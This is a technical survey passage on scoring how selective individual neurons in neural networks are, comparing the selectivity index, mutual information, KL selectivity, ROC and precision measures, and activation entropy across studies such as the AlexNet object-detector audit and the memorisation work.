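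You can skip the shuffling if every class and bin contains many inputs. Bâ recalls that, by Wilks' theorem, if a neuron's response is unrelated to the class, their mutual information in bits, multiplied by 2N ln 2, follows a chi-square distribution with (bins − 1)(classes − 1) degrees of freedom, where N is the number of inputs. For two bins, ten classes and 1,000 inputs, the 5% threshold is 0.012 bits.

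Some researchers also divide the corrected score by the spread of the shuffled scores. The resulting z-score shows how confident one can be that a neuron carries any information, but it is a poor measure of how much. Sheintuch and colleagues found that the z-score increases with the amount of data, and that it also increases with the cell's activity when it is computed from their measure of how specific a cell's firing is.

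Chance affects the other two scores as well. With 50 images in each of 1,000 classes, the random half-active neuron will typically be on for about 37 images in the class where it is on most often. That gives it an index of about 0.19 and a KL selectivity of about 0.17 bits. These are far below a perfect detector's scores of 1 and 9.97 bits, but they could be mistaken for weak selectivity. To guard against this, one can pick each neuron's preferred class using half of the images and compute its score for that class on the other half.

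### What the selectivity index gets wrong

The index can be low whether a neuron has a little information about every class or complete information. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 for class 1, 11 for class 2 and so on up to 19 for class 10. Its activation identifies the class without error, and with ten bins its mutual information is the maximum possible, 3.32 bits. But its highest class mean is 19 and its mean for the other classes is 14, so its index is only 5/33, or 0.15.

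A neuron can reach the maximum index even if it rarely activates. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for ten of the 100 inputs in class 1 and 0 for everything else. Its index is 1, the same as A's, although it misses 90% of the class. Its mutual information is 0.03 bits and its KL selectivity 0.21 bits, both far below A's. The index cannot distinguish this neuron from A because it depends only on the ratio between class means, which is infinite whenever one mean is positive and the other is zero. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in AlexNet, an early image classifier with 1,000 classes, that has an index of 0.92 but outputs zero for 596,734 of 721,536 images.

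The index is also worse at distinguishing one preferred class from several when there are many classes. A neuron that is fully on for ten classes out of 1,000 and off for the rest has an index of 0.98.

The index also fails when activations can be negative. If a neuron's mean is 1 for its preferred class and −0.5 for the others, the index is 1.5/0.5, or 3. If the mean for the others is −1, the denominator is zero. This matters in practice because many recent networks replace the ReLU with the GELU, a smooth function whose output is slightly negative for some inputs. *Feature contamination* (2024) uses absolute values in the denominator and compares the highest class mean with the mean over all classes, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. But whenever the highest mean is positive and the overall mean is negative, the numerator and denominator are equal. The score is then almost exactly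 1, even if the means are only 0.01 and −0.01. Mutual information and KL selectivity avoid this problem because they depend only on which bin an activation falls into.

### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Several recent measures also compare class means, but in different ways. The Receptor Selectivity Index in *Olfactory-Inspired Sparse Combinatorial Coding for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (2026) subtracts the lowest class mean from the highest and divides by the highest. Neuron A scores 1 and E scores 0.5, but B also scores 1, as would a neuron that was on for nine classes out of ten. A score of 1 therefore shows that at least one class leaves the neuron silent, not that the neuron prefers one class. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses two scores to measure how group-specific a neuron is, one based on entropy and a simpler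 one called purity, which it describes as less informative.

*ConceptTracer* (2026) computes a neuron's normalised mutual information with each concept in a list, then defines its selectivity for a concept as that concept's share of the total. If the ten classes serve as the concepts, B's share for each class is 0.10, which correctly shows no preference. A's share for class 1 is only 0.76, because when A is on, it also rules out the other nine classes and so provides a little information about each. Shares also depend on the list, and tend to be higher when it is shorter. A neuron can have a high share even when its total is close to zero, so *ConceptTracer* reports both the share and the mutual information, with a p-value for each.

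*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) uses ranks instead of raw mutual information. A neuron's "surprisal" for a concept is the negative logarithm of the fraction of neurons with at least as much mutual information with that concept. Selectivity is again one concept's share of the neuron's total surprisal. Knauer and Rodner applied this to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, using hospital records with diagnosis codes as the concepts. The clearest case was a neuron with 73% of its surprisal on congenital malformations. In two of the four prediction tasks, the best neuron-diagnosis pair was statistically significant.

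A drawback of ranks, compared with raw mutual information, is that some neuron must come first for every concept, even if no neuron carries any information about it. One TabPFN neuron ranked first of all 2,304 for transport accidents but had a p-value of 1.00 after correction for multiple testing. Ranking first among N neurons gives an uncorrected p-value of 1/N, and the correction multiplies it by more than N, so the result is capped at 1. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that significance effectively depends on the selectivity score alone.

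*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) applies mutual information to spiking networks, whose neurons emit all-or-nothing pulses. Each neuron can emit up to four pulses per image, so the pulse counts can be used directly as bins. The study first excludes neurons that average fewer than 0.01 pulses per presentation, about 9.5% of the total, including the nearly silent ones whose scores are hardest to estimate. It then computes mutual information with the full set of 100 labels and with each class separately.

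All these measures need labels, so they cannot detect selectivity for a feature that nobody has labelled. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) avoids this by giving a vision-language model the 20 images that activate a neuron most strongly, with maps of where in each image the neuron responds. The model judges whether the neuron responds to one visual feature or to several unrelated ones. This could identify a neuron that responds to striped textures in a network trained to name animals. But the 20 strongest images provide no evidence about the neuron's weaker responses, so a neuron could be judged selective even if it also responds moderately to many other things.

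### Choosing a score

KL selectivity is the best of the three main scores for finding detectors of single classes, provided the bins can separate neurons like E and each neuron is active for a reasonable number of inputs. Mutual information, corrected by shuffling, is better for finding neurons that help to tell many classes apart, or for measuring how much a change in training affects the information in individual neurons. Mutual information is poor at finding single-class detectors when there are hundreds of classes.

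The selectivity index is useful as a quick screen for ReLU networks, and its results are easy to compare across studies because many report it. It should be reported with the neuron's mean activation or the share of inputs that activate it, to expose near-silent neurons. Its main advantage over the other two measures is that it is differentiable, so researchers can include it in the training objective to raise or lower selectivity directly. Binned scores can't be used this way because they change in jumps.

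A single number per neuron is not enough to choose a set of neurons that covers every class. Amjad and colleagues suggest keeping the full list of D(y) values for each neuron. One can then choose the highest-scoring neurons for each class in turn, so that neurons for an easily recognised class don't fill the whole set.

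## Testing how well one neuron classifies by itself

A more direct way to score a neuron is to use it alone as a classifier and measure the percentage of answers it gets right. This percentage is easier to interpret than a number of bits, but it can mislead badly when the class is rare. Much of the dispute over whether image classifiers contain "object detectors" comes from this problem.

### From a threshold to a score

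The experimenter splits the recorded activations into two parts. They use the first part to choose the neuron's threshold and the answers to give above and below it, then count the correct answers on the second part. This works for neuron E, which looked constant with a threshold at zero, because the first part shows that its threshold should be between 1 and 2.

If the answer must be one of the ten classes, A and B both score 20%, against 10% for guessing. Answering "class 1" when A is on is right for all 100 inputs, and answering any one of the other nine classes when A is off is right for 100 of the 900 inputs. B leaves five equally likely classes whether it is on or off, so choosing one of them is right a fifth of the time. One threshold allows only two answers, so no neuron can score above 20% on ten equally common classes, or above 0.2% on 1,000. The neuron from the previous section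 whose output rises from 10 for class 1 to 19 for class 10 scores 20% with one threshold but would score 100% with nine.

Most studies therefore test how well a neuron separates one class from all the others. Recall is the share of the class's images that activate the neuron above a chosen threshold. Specificity is the share of other images that fall below the threshold, and precision is the share of images above it that belong to the class. The example neurons score as follows for detecting class 1, with the threshold at 1.5 for E and 0.5 for the rest.

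| Neuron | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Informedness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| B | 60% | 100% | 56% | 78% | 0.56 | 20% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 10% |
| D | 90% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 | none |
| E | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 100% |

B is less accurate than D, which always predicts no because it is dead. Choosing each threshold to maximise accuracy would set B's so high that B also always predicted no, and B, C and D would all score 90%. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging recall and specificity, so always predicting no scores 50% however rare the class is. Informedness, which is recall plus specificity minus 1, rescales balanced accuracy so that guessing scores 0. Powers (2020) warns in *Evaluation* that a system with lower informedness can look better on accuracy, precision or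 recall, as D does here on accuracy.

### Measures that cover every threshold

A neuron with many activation levels has a different recall and specificity at each threshold, and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the trade-off between them. In an example from *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), one threshold accepts 31% of the positive examples and rejects 94.6% of the negative ones. Lowering the threshold accepts more examples of both kinds. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random member of the class activates the neuron more than a random non-member, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. If a neuron has only two activation levels, its AUC equals its balanced accuracy, so neuron B's AUC is 0.78.

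An area near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because it means the neuron's activation is reliably low for the class. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore lists neurons with areas of 0.2 or less as well as those with 0.8 or more.

The area can be close to 1 even for a neuron that is usually wrong when it is on. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common classes, and a neuron is on for every image of its class and for 1% of all other images. Its AUC is 0.995, but its precision is only 9%, because 1% of the images in the other 999 classes is about ten times the number of images in its own class. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, make the same point about rare classes in general and recommend plotting precision against recall. Average precision summarises that plot. To compute it, the experimenter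 gradually lowers the threshold, records the precision each time another member of the class passes it, and averages these values. A scores 1 and B scores 0.2.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures of how well a concept describes a neuron. They ran two checks. The first deleted half of a concept's labels at random, which should lower the score of a correct description, and the second added extra labels. Only five measures passed both: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Neuron A shows why the area under the ROC curve (AUC) failed. If half of the class 1 images lose their label, the neuron's AUC falls only from 1 to 0.97, while its average precision falls to 0.5.

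Average precision also has a drawback, because it changes with the mix of images. If the test set contained equal numbers of class 1 images and others, B's average precision would rise from 0.2 to 0.69 without any change in B, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 78%. It is therefore best to report one measure of each kind, along with how common the class is.

### Picking the best of many neurons

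A neuron's score can also be too high if researchers chose the neuron using the same images they test it on. Suppose class 1 has only ten images and 1,000 neurons each switch on at random for half of all inputs. About one of them will be on for all ten images. Its balanced accuracy will be about 75%, but on new images it will fall to 50%. With 100 images of class 1 and 900 others, the best of the 1,000 neurons would still reach about 58%. The guide *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this reuse of data circular analysis, or "double dipping".

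The remedy, as with a neuron's preferred class, is to choose on one set of images and measure on another. A randomised baseline also helps, because it shows how high the best score gets by chance. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of models trained on protein sequences, assigns each neuron to the concept that gives it the highest AUC, then repeats the search with randomly chosen positions in place of the concepts.

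The most famous single-neuron accuracies come from a study that used its test set to pick the best neuron. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections on unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. They tested every neuron on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces. For each neuron, they tried 20 equally spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation and kept the best accuracy. They repeated this for cat faces and human bodies, with the same proportion of positive images.

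| Best accuracy | Faces | Cat faces | Human bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering no | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron before training | 67.0% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0% | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| Best neuron after training | 81.7% | 74.8% | 76.7% |

For the linear filters, Le and colleagues used random patches from the training images and compared them with each test image. Always answering no is 64.8% accurate, which makes the face neuron's 81.7% less impressive, but the neuron still makes only about half as many errors (about 6,800 instead of 13,026).

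Choosing the best neuron after testing many explains little of this result. With 37,000 images, chance shifts an accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points, and the best neuron before training, chosen the same way, reached only 67%. A more serious concern is that the faces and distractors came from different photograph collections, so a neuron could score well by responding to some other difference between them. However, when Le and colleagues removed images with detectable faces from the training set, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%. Much of the performance therefore depended on having faces in the training images.

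### What counts as a detector

The strictest standard comes from the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues. They call a neuron localist, or a "grandmother cell", if every member of one class activates it more than any non-member does. The nickname refers to a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Neurons A and E meet this standard, but B does not. According to Gale and colleagues, Bowers's group found many such neurons in small recurrent networks, which process sequences, when the task was to recall a series of words, but none when the networks learned letters or words one at a time. The group argues that if a network had to hold several words at once, overlapping patterns would blend into an ambiguous mixture, whereas separate neurons would not.

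In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used a much looser standard. They showed online workers the 60 images that activated a neuron most strongly, and asked them to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit. If more than 75% of the images fitted, they accepted the theme as the neuron's concept. About 60% of the neurons in each layer passed. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) pointed out that even if a neuron's ten strongest images are all cats, its response to other cats is unknown. They used average precision, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, and found neurons resembling grandmother cells for only a few of 20 classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats.

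In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared where in an image a neuron responds with where a concept appears. They treated each neuron as active at the 0.5% of positions, across all images, where it responded most strongly. They then calculated the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the active region and the labelled concept overlap, divided by the total area they cover. They counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeded 0.04.

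*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this cut-off as surprisingly low and notes that even the best published examples reach only 0.3. How lenient the cut-off is depends on the size of the concept. If the concept covers the same area as the neuron's active region, an IoU of 0.04 requires only 8% of that region to lie on the concept. If the concept covers ten times the area, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, and reaching 0.04 requires 42%. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. They also found that randomly rotating a layer's activations, which mixes the neurons without losing information, reduced the number of distinct concepts with a matching neuron by 80%. The matches are therefore a property of the individual neurons, even if many of the matches are weak.

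A more recent standard measures only recall. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) confirms a neuron's label if the neuron activates for at least 80% of newly collected images of the concept, however often it activates for other images. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, applied this standard to 64 neurons in a scene classifier and confirmed 32. These neurons also activated for 23% to 78% of images of other concepts. The "dishwasher" neuron activated for 96% of dishwasher images and 25% of others, which gives a balanced accuracy of 86%. The "fence" neuron has a balanced accuracy of only 60%, because it activated for 99% of fence images but also 78% of others. On a second, smaller batch of images, five of the 32 fell below 80%, as one would expect of neurons that had only just passed.

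Raising the threshold reduces the unwanted activations. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) reports that a crosswalk neuron's activation was above zero for 28% of non-crosswalk images from Google, but above 20% of its maximum for only 7%. A higher threshold can also miss more crosswalks, so judging the neuron as a classifier also requires the recall at each threshold.

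### The AlexNet audit

Gale and colleagues compared several of these standards on AlexNet. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded 233 neurons in the last convolutional layer and 2,738 and 2,239 in the next two layers, fc6 and fc7. For each neuron, they computed the selectivity index, the precision among the 60 images that activated it most, and the highest informedness over all classes and thresholds. They also measured recall at perfect precision, which is the share of a class's images that activate the neuron more than any image of another class does. A localist neuron scores 1 on this measure.

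The results depended heavily on the measure. In fc7, 1,487 neurons had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No neuron in any layer was localist. The best recall at perfect precision was 0.08, achieved by fc7.255, which had an index of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97 for monarch butterflies. Across neurons, the highest informedness correlated only 0.14 with the index and 0.15 with precision, so a neuron's rank on one measure does little to predict its rank on another.

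Many of the high index values were not specific to one class. The average fc7 neuron scored 0.85 for its best class and 0.83 for its second-best. One neuron had an index of 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was the orangutan, at 14%.

The mostly silent neuron from the previous section, fc6.1199, also responds to butterflies and has an index of 0.92. Of the 60 images that activate it most strongly, 59 are monarch butterflies, so it is clearly a monarch detector by the standard of Zhou and colleagues. But those 59 are less than 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the set, and 72 monarchs do not activate it at all. Its highest informedness is 0.82, reached at a lower threshold where Gale and colleagues report a "false alarm rate" above 99%.

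The reported false-alarm rate is the share of images above the threshold that are not butterflies. The term normally means the share of non-butterflies that lie above the threshold, and the paper defines it that way. This ordinary rate is far lower, at most about 12%, because informedness equals recall minus the ordinary rate, and the 72 monarch images that do not activate the neuron limit recall to 94%. But 12% of 720,295 images could still be about 88,000 images, far more than the number of butterflies.

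Only about one image in 580 is a monarch, so a detector that correctly classified 99% of monarchs and 99% of other images would still do badly on the reported measure, with a "false alarm rate" of 85%. Recall at perfect precision is also a harsh test in a set this large, because a single mislabelled photograph with a high activation could reduce it to almost zero.

Gale and colleagues also tested whether people could name what a neuron responds to. For each of about 2,300 hidden neurons, they generated 100 images that strongly activated it, then asked volunteers whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 4.3% of neurons in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% in fc6, compared with 59.3% of the output neurons.

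Finally, Gale and colleagues examined neurons that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in two other networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. One VGG-16 neuron was active for 99% of buses but also for 49% of other images. Its average activation was ten times higher for buses, and 53 of its 100 strongest images were buses. They consider this poor for a detector, but buses made up only 0.3% of the test images, so 53% is about 180 times the chance level.

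The audit shows that a neuron can have a high selectivity index, or top images that all show one thing, without being a reliable detector of a class. The neurons could still have clear meanings that the audit missed, because for AlexNet it tested them only against the network's 1,000 output classes. A neuron that responded to all dogs would fail as a detector of any one breed, and one that responded to wheels would fail as a detector of any one type of vehicle.

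Other research suggests that neurons often respond to several classes. *The mechanism underlying successful deep learning* (2023) tested single neurons by silencing every connection into an output layer except those from one neuron. In the thirteenth layer of its network, each of the 512 neurons was selective for one small cluster of labels, usually three out of ten. *Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi* (Koresh, 2025) reports similar clusters, with some noise, in a transformer that classifies images. Such neurons resemble B more than A, and testing them against any single class will underestimate how well they classify.

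### The case for object detectors

The strongest evidence for object detectors comes from concepts that a network was never trained to label. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 365 types of scene, such as airfields and kitchens. They used Network Dissection to match one neuron, unit 150, to airplanes, with an IoU of 0.09. They then tested the neuron on ImageNet photographs, which the network had never seen. A single threshold on its peak activation in each image separated the two airplane classes from the other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. This test is more demanding than the AlexNet audit, which used the network's own classes and only images that it had classified correctly. A later section covers the 2020 study's experiment of removing neurons to see whether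 the network used them.

The two groups' measurements differ less than their conclusions. An informedness of 0.82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91%, so the butterfly neuron that Gale and colleagues reject scores higher on Bau and colleagues' measure than the airplane neuron, unit 150. Conversely, because airplanes make up only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, about 99% of the ImageNet images that activate unit 150 above its threshold would not be airplanes if its recall and specificity were both 85.6%.

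The remaining disagreement is largely about the word "detector", as Gale and colleagues acknowledge. One standard they consider reasonable requires a neuron to have, at some threshold, more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The second condition requires a precision above 50%, which is much harder to reach for a class that makes up one image in 580 than for one that makes up half the images.

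A neuron may also have low recall because different neurons respond to different examples of the same class. Zhou and colleagues found six lamp neurons in their scene network, each responding to a particular type of lamp, and nine neurons for people at different scales or doing different things. Each would miss most lamps or most people if tested alone. Agrawal and colleagues measured how many neurons a simple classifier needed to reach 90% of the performance it achieved with all 256 in a layer. It needed 15 for people and 20 for cats, but 100 for cows and sofas.

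## What high-entropy and low-entropy neurons encode

A neuron's activation entropy depends only on how many inputs fall into each bin, not on which inputs they are. With two bins, a neuron that is on for 50 of 50,000 images has an entropy of 0.011 bits, whether those 50 images all show one species of bird or have nothing in common. Its entropy would be the same if it were off for those 50 and on for the rest. High entropy is just as ambiguous, so finding out what a neuron encodes requires looking at the inputs that activate it.

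### Why a perfect detector can look constant

Suppose there are C equally common classes, and a neuron is on for every image of one class and off for everything else. It is on with probability 1/C, so its entropy in bits is

H = (1/C) log₂ C + (1 − 1/C) log₂ [C / (C − 1)]

When C is large, the entropy is close to (log₂ C + 1.44)/C. It falls towards zero as classes are added, because C grows much faster than log₂ C.

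| Classes | Share of images that activate the detector | Entropy | KL selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 9.97 |

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a neuron that perfectly detects one class is off for 99.9% of images and its output is almost constant. A neuron that switches on at random for 1% of images has about seven times its entropy. A neuron that responds to 120 related classes, such as breeds of dog, has an entropy of 0.53 bits, so neurons for broad categories also score higher than neurons for narrow ones.

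Such detectors can be important despite their low score. A thousand of them, one per class, identify the class of every image. Ten neurons that each divide the classes in half in a different way could do the same, because ten on/off neurons have 1,024 possible patterns. Each of those ten has an entropy of about 1 bit, so ranking by entropy would put them all above the 1,000 detectors, even though either group is enough by itself.

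### Checks that separate the cases

| Entropy | What the neuron may be | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Dead | It outputs zero for every input, even in a large sample |
| Near zero | Always on | It never outputs zero; finer bins show whether it varies |
| Near zero | Detector of a rare class | Most of the held-out inputs that activate it belong to one class |
| Near zero | Tied to a few memorised examples | It responds to those training examples but not to similar new ones |
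| High | Splits the classes | Its mutual information with the label is close to its entropy |
| High | General feature that later layers use | Its mutual information is low, but removing it lowers accuracy |
| High | Variation irrelevant to the task | Its mutual information is low, and accuracy survives its removal, even together with similar neurons |

The share of zero activations separates dead neurons from those that are always on, but a small sample can make a rare-class detector look dead. If a neuron responds to one image in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no image that activates it. With 10,000 images, this almost never happens.

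It is hard to tell whether a high-entropy neuron encodes a general feature or irrelevant variation, because both can have low mutual information with the label. Removing the neuron may not distinguish them either, because another neuron may be redundant with it, so the last check removes similar neurons together.

### Three groups in a network trained on source code

Saletta and Ferretti (2021), in *Mining Program Properties From Neural Networks Trained on Source Code Embeddings*, used entropy to look for interesting neurons without using labels. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, on numerical summaries of Java methods (named blocks of code) from popular GitHub projects. They recorded each neuron's activations for 10,000 methods, sorted the activations into 1,000 equal intervals and computed the neuron's entropy from the number in each interval.

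The neurons formed three groups. Many scored at or near zero because they almost never activated. Many others had high scores because their activations spread over a wide range. A small group scored between 0.03 and 1 and activated for only a few methods. Saletta and Ferretti considered this group the most interesting and examined nine low-entropy neurons.

Saletta and Ferretti list the methods that most strongly activate two neurons with low but non-zero entropy. For one neuron, the methods all came from the same project, and most had names that suggest looking up database records. For the other, the methods came from several projects, and the researchers could find no common property even after reading the code. This is weak evidence that neurons with low but non-zero entropy are meaningful, particularly without a matching list for high-entropy neurons. Saletta and Ferretti call the high-entropy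 group "barely useful" for characterising programs, yet in their labelled tests a single neuron separated complex methods from simple ones with 89% accuracy. Such a neuron could have high entropy if its activation rose gradually with complexity.

The published algorithm also passes the raw counts through a softmax. Anyone repeating the work should instead divide the counts by their total, as in the ordinary entropy formula. For example, a neuron that is silent for 9,900 methods and gives a different activation for each of the other 100 has an entropy of 0.15 bits under the ordinary formula. The softmax exponentiates the counts, so the bin with 9,900 methods gets practically all the probability and the entropy is zero, which would put this neuron in the inactive group. The groups that Saletta and Ferretti describe fit the ordinary formula better.

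*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* reports a stronger test, with labels, on a neuron in the language model Pythia-6.9B that responded to JavaScript and closely matched a neuron in a separately trained model. The researchers used its activation alone to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages, and it reached an F1-score of 0.98. Another neuron that activated on JavaScript text but had no such match scored 0.09, compared with 0.06 for random selection. A good JavaScript detector would be inactive on most ordinary prose, so its entropy would be low there but much higher on a collection of code.

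### Neurons tied to single training images

A neuron that is on for only five of 50,000 training images has an entropy of 0.0015 bits, lower than that of a one-class detector on ImageNet. In *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) looked for such neurons using a score called UnitMem. UnitMem is the class selectivity index computed over single training images instead of classes, with the neuron's activation for each image averaged over randomly altered versions of that image. The score is 1 if only one image activates the neuron.

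Wang and colleagues mainly studied encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. These encoders learned without labels, largely by recognising altered versions of the same image. Neurons with high scores appeared in every layer, including the first. On 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, most of an encoder's neurons scored higher for a single image than for a class. In a classifier of the same design trained with labels, most neurons in the later layers scored higher for a class than for a single image.

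However, a high UnitMem score does not prove memorisation. A neuron that perfectly detects one class in 100 scores 0.98, because its class makes up only 1% of the images. Even a neuron unrelated to any class can score high. If its activations follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, the largest of 10,000 activations will typically be about ten times the mean, which gives a UnitMem of about 0.8. Its score for classes will be only about 0.1, because averaging over 100 images smooths out the extremes. The same arithmetic applies to both kinds of training, so the contrast between them is better evidence than the scores themselves.

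Wang and colleagues also found that the images that produced the highest scores tended to be those the encoder as a whole had memorised most, judged by comparison with encoders trained without them. Training with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one image, lowered the average score, although some neurons still scored high.

Wang and colleagues also set neurons to zero and trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output. On CIFAR-10, removing the 10% of neurons with the highest UnitMem in each layer lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 53.0%. Removing a random 10% lowered it to 58.1%, and removing the lowest-scoring 10% lowered it to 62.6%. They had expected this order because earlier work suggested that memorisation helps encoders with new tasks. But a neuron that responded to only one training image would not respond to the test images, so removing it could hardly change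 test accuracy. Many of the high-scoring neurons must therefore respond to new images, which makes them look more like detectors of rare features. Computing the same score on images the network has never seen would help distinguish neurons that memorise single images from neurons that detect rare features.

Memorising examples does not necessarily produce low-entropy neurons. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) added random noise to the one, two or three neurons that seemed most critical, and reported that a few neurons contribute most to memorising examples from minority groups. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied models trained on data with some wrong answers. It replaced neurons' activations with those from an earlier stage of training, when the model still answered the mislabelled examples correctly, and found that memorisation was instead spread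 over many neurons and relied on the same computations that the model used to generalise.

### How entropy changes with depth

Amjad and colleagues compared entropy between layers in fully connected networks, using two bins and averaging over 50 training runs for MNIST and FashionMNIST. Neurons in the second hidden layer generally had higher entropy and higher mutual information with the label than those in the first. In 35 runs on CIFAR-10 with four hidden layers, both scores rose only slightly from the second layer to the fourth. Many neurons in these layers were inactive, and only about 70 of 250 in the third layer seemed active. The first layer's neurons had high entropy but little mutual information, probably because they encode general features that reveal the class only in combination.

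*Neurons Activation Visualization and Information Theoretic Analysis* seems to report the opposite. For images of a single class, the entropy of a layer's activation pattern fell with depth in CIFAR classifiers with two, four or six fully connected layers. In a poorly trained network with 39% accuracy, entropy rose before it fell. Versions of that network with one and two fewer layers reached 63% and 66% accuracy.

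The 2019 study measured softmax entropy, which uses only each neuron's average output for a class and so doesn't measure entropy within a class. Neuron C, which is on for half of each class, has the same average as a neuron that always outputs 0.5. Swapping one for the other leaves the softmax entropy unchanged, although the within-class entropy is 1 bit for C and 0 for the constant neuron. If the study had found a fall in within-class entropy, the two results together would imply that mutual information rises, as Amjad and colleagues found, because mutual information is total entropy minus within-class entropy.

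Softmax entropy also depends on scale. Two neurons with averages of 1 and 0 give 0.84 bits, but averages of 10 and 0 give less than 0.001 bits. The fall in entropy with depth could therefore come partly from larger activations in later layers. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) uses the same formula on one input at a time, so the same caution applies.

The two findings are therefore compatible, but neither they nor the rise in total entropy and mutual information show that within-class entropy falls with depth. For example, if average entropy rises from 0.7 to 0.9 bits between two layers and mutual information rises from 0.1 to 0.4 bits, within-class entropy falls from 0.6 to 0.5 bits. If mutual information rises only to 0.2 bits, within-class entropy rises to 0.7 bits. Subtracting each neuron's mutual information from its entropy, layer by layer, would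 show whether within-class entropy falls.

*On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* measured each neuron's entropy within classes, but over training instead of across depth. It left out zeros, so the measure reflects how much a neuron's response varies when the neuron is on. Total entropy fell as accuracy rose, with correlations between −0.87 and −0.95 on four datasets. Within classes, the correlation was negative for all nine classes of plant images and eight of ten classes of clothing, but positive for seven of ten CIFAR-10 classes. The CIFAR-10 network reached only 46% accuracy on its training data. Total entropy did not fall in networks trained on shuffled labels, but these networks learned almost nothing, reaching only 11% to 12% training accuracy, so the result does not show what happens when a network memorises.

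The rise in each neuron's mutual information has another consequence. A layer as a whole cannot contain more information about the class than the layer that feeds it, so if single neurons become more informative, their information must overlap more. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, measure this with an average degree of redundancy:

r = (sum of each neuron's mutual information with the label) / (mutual information of the whole layer with the label)

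For three identical neurons that each determine the label, r is 3. If the neurons' information is entirely synergistic, r is 0. Both hidden layers in the MNIST networks are the same size, so a higher average per neuron means a higher sum. Joint information cannot rise from one layer to the next, so r must increase with the sum. A neuron with high entropy and high mutual information in a later layer may therefore be easier to replace than a lower-scoring neuron in an earlier one.

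### What low entropy means in the CLIP study

In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) searched for interpretable neurons by looking for low category entropy. They studied the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using 500 synthetic images. Each image contained one to five objects, with five possible shapes, six colours and five positions. For each of 24,576 neurons, they took the 30 images that activated it most, counted how often each of these 16 features appeared, and computed the entropy of the resulting shares. This entropy reaches its maximum of 4 bits when all 16 features are equally common.

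A neuron has low category entropy if a few features dominate its 30 strongest images, even if its activation varies a lot. For example, if images are equally likely to contain one, two, three, four or five objects, about 40% of them contain something red. A perfect detector of red objects then has an activation entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum for two bins, but its category entropy is lower than that of a neuron with no preference. A neuron whose activation ranges only from 1.000 to 1.001 can also have low category entropy, because its 30 strongest images could all show red squares.

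Low category entropy does not guarantee that a neuron encodes a single feature either. Every object has a shape, a colour and a position, so neurons that prefer a combination of these get the lowest scores. If each of the 30 images showed one red object of random shape in a random position, red would account for only a third of the features counted, and the entropy would be 3.1 bits. The entropy would be 2.4 bits for a neuron that prefers red squares, and 1.6 bits for one that prefers red squares in the top left corner.

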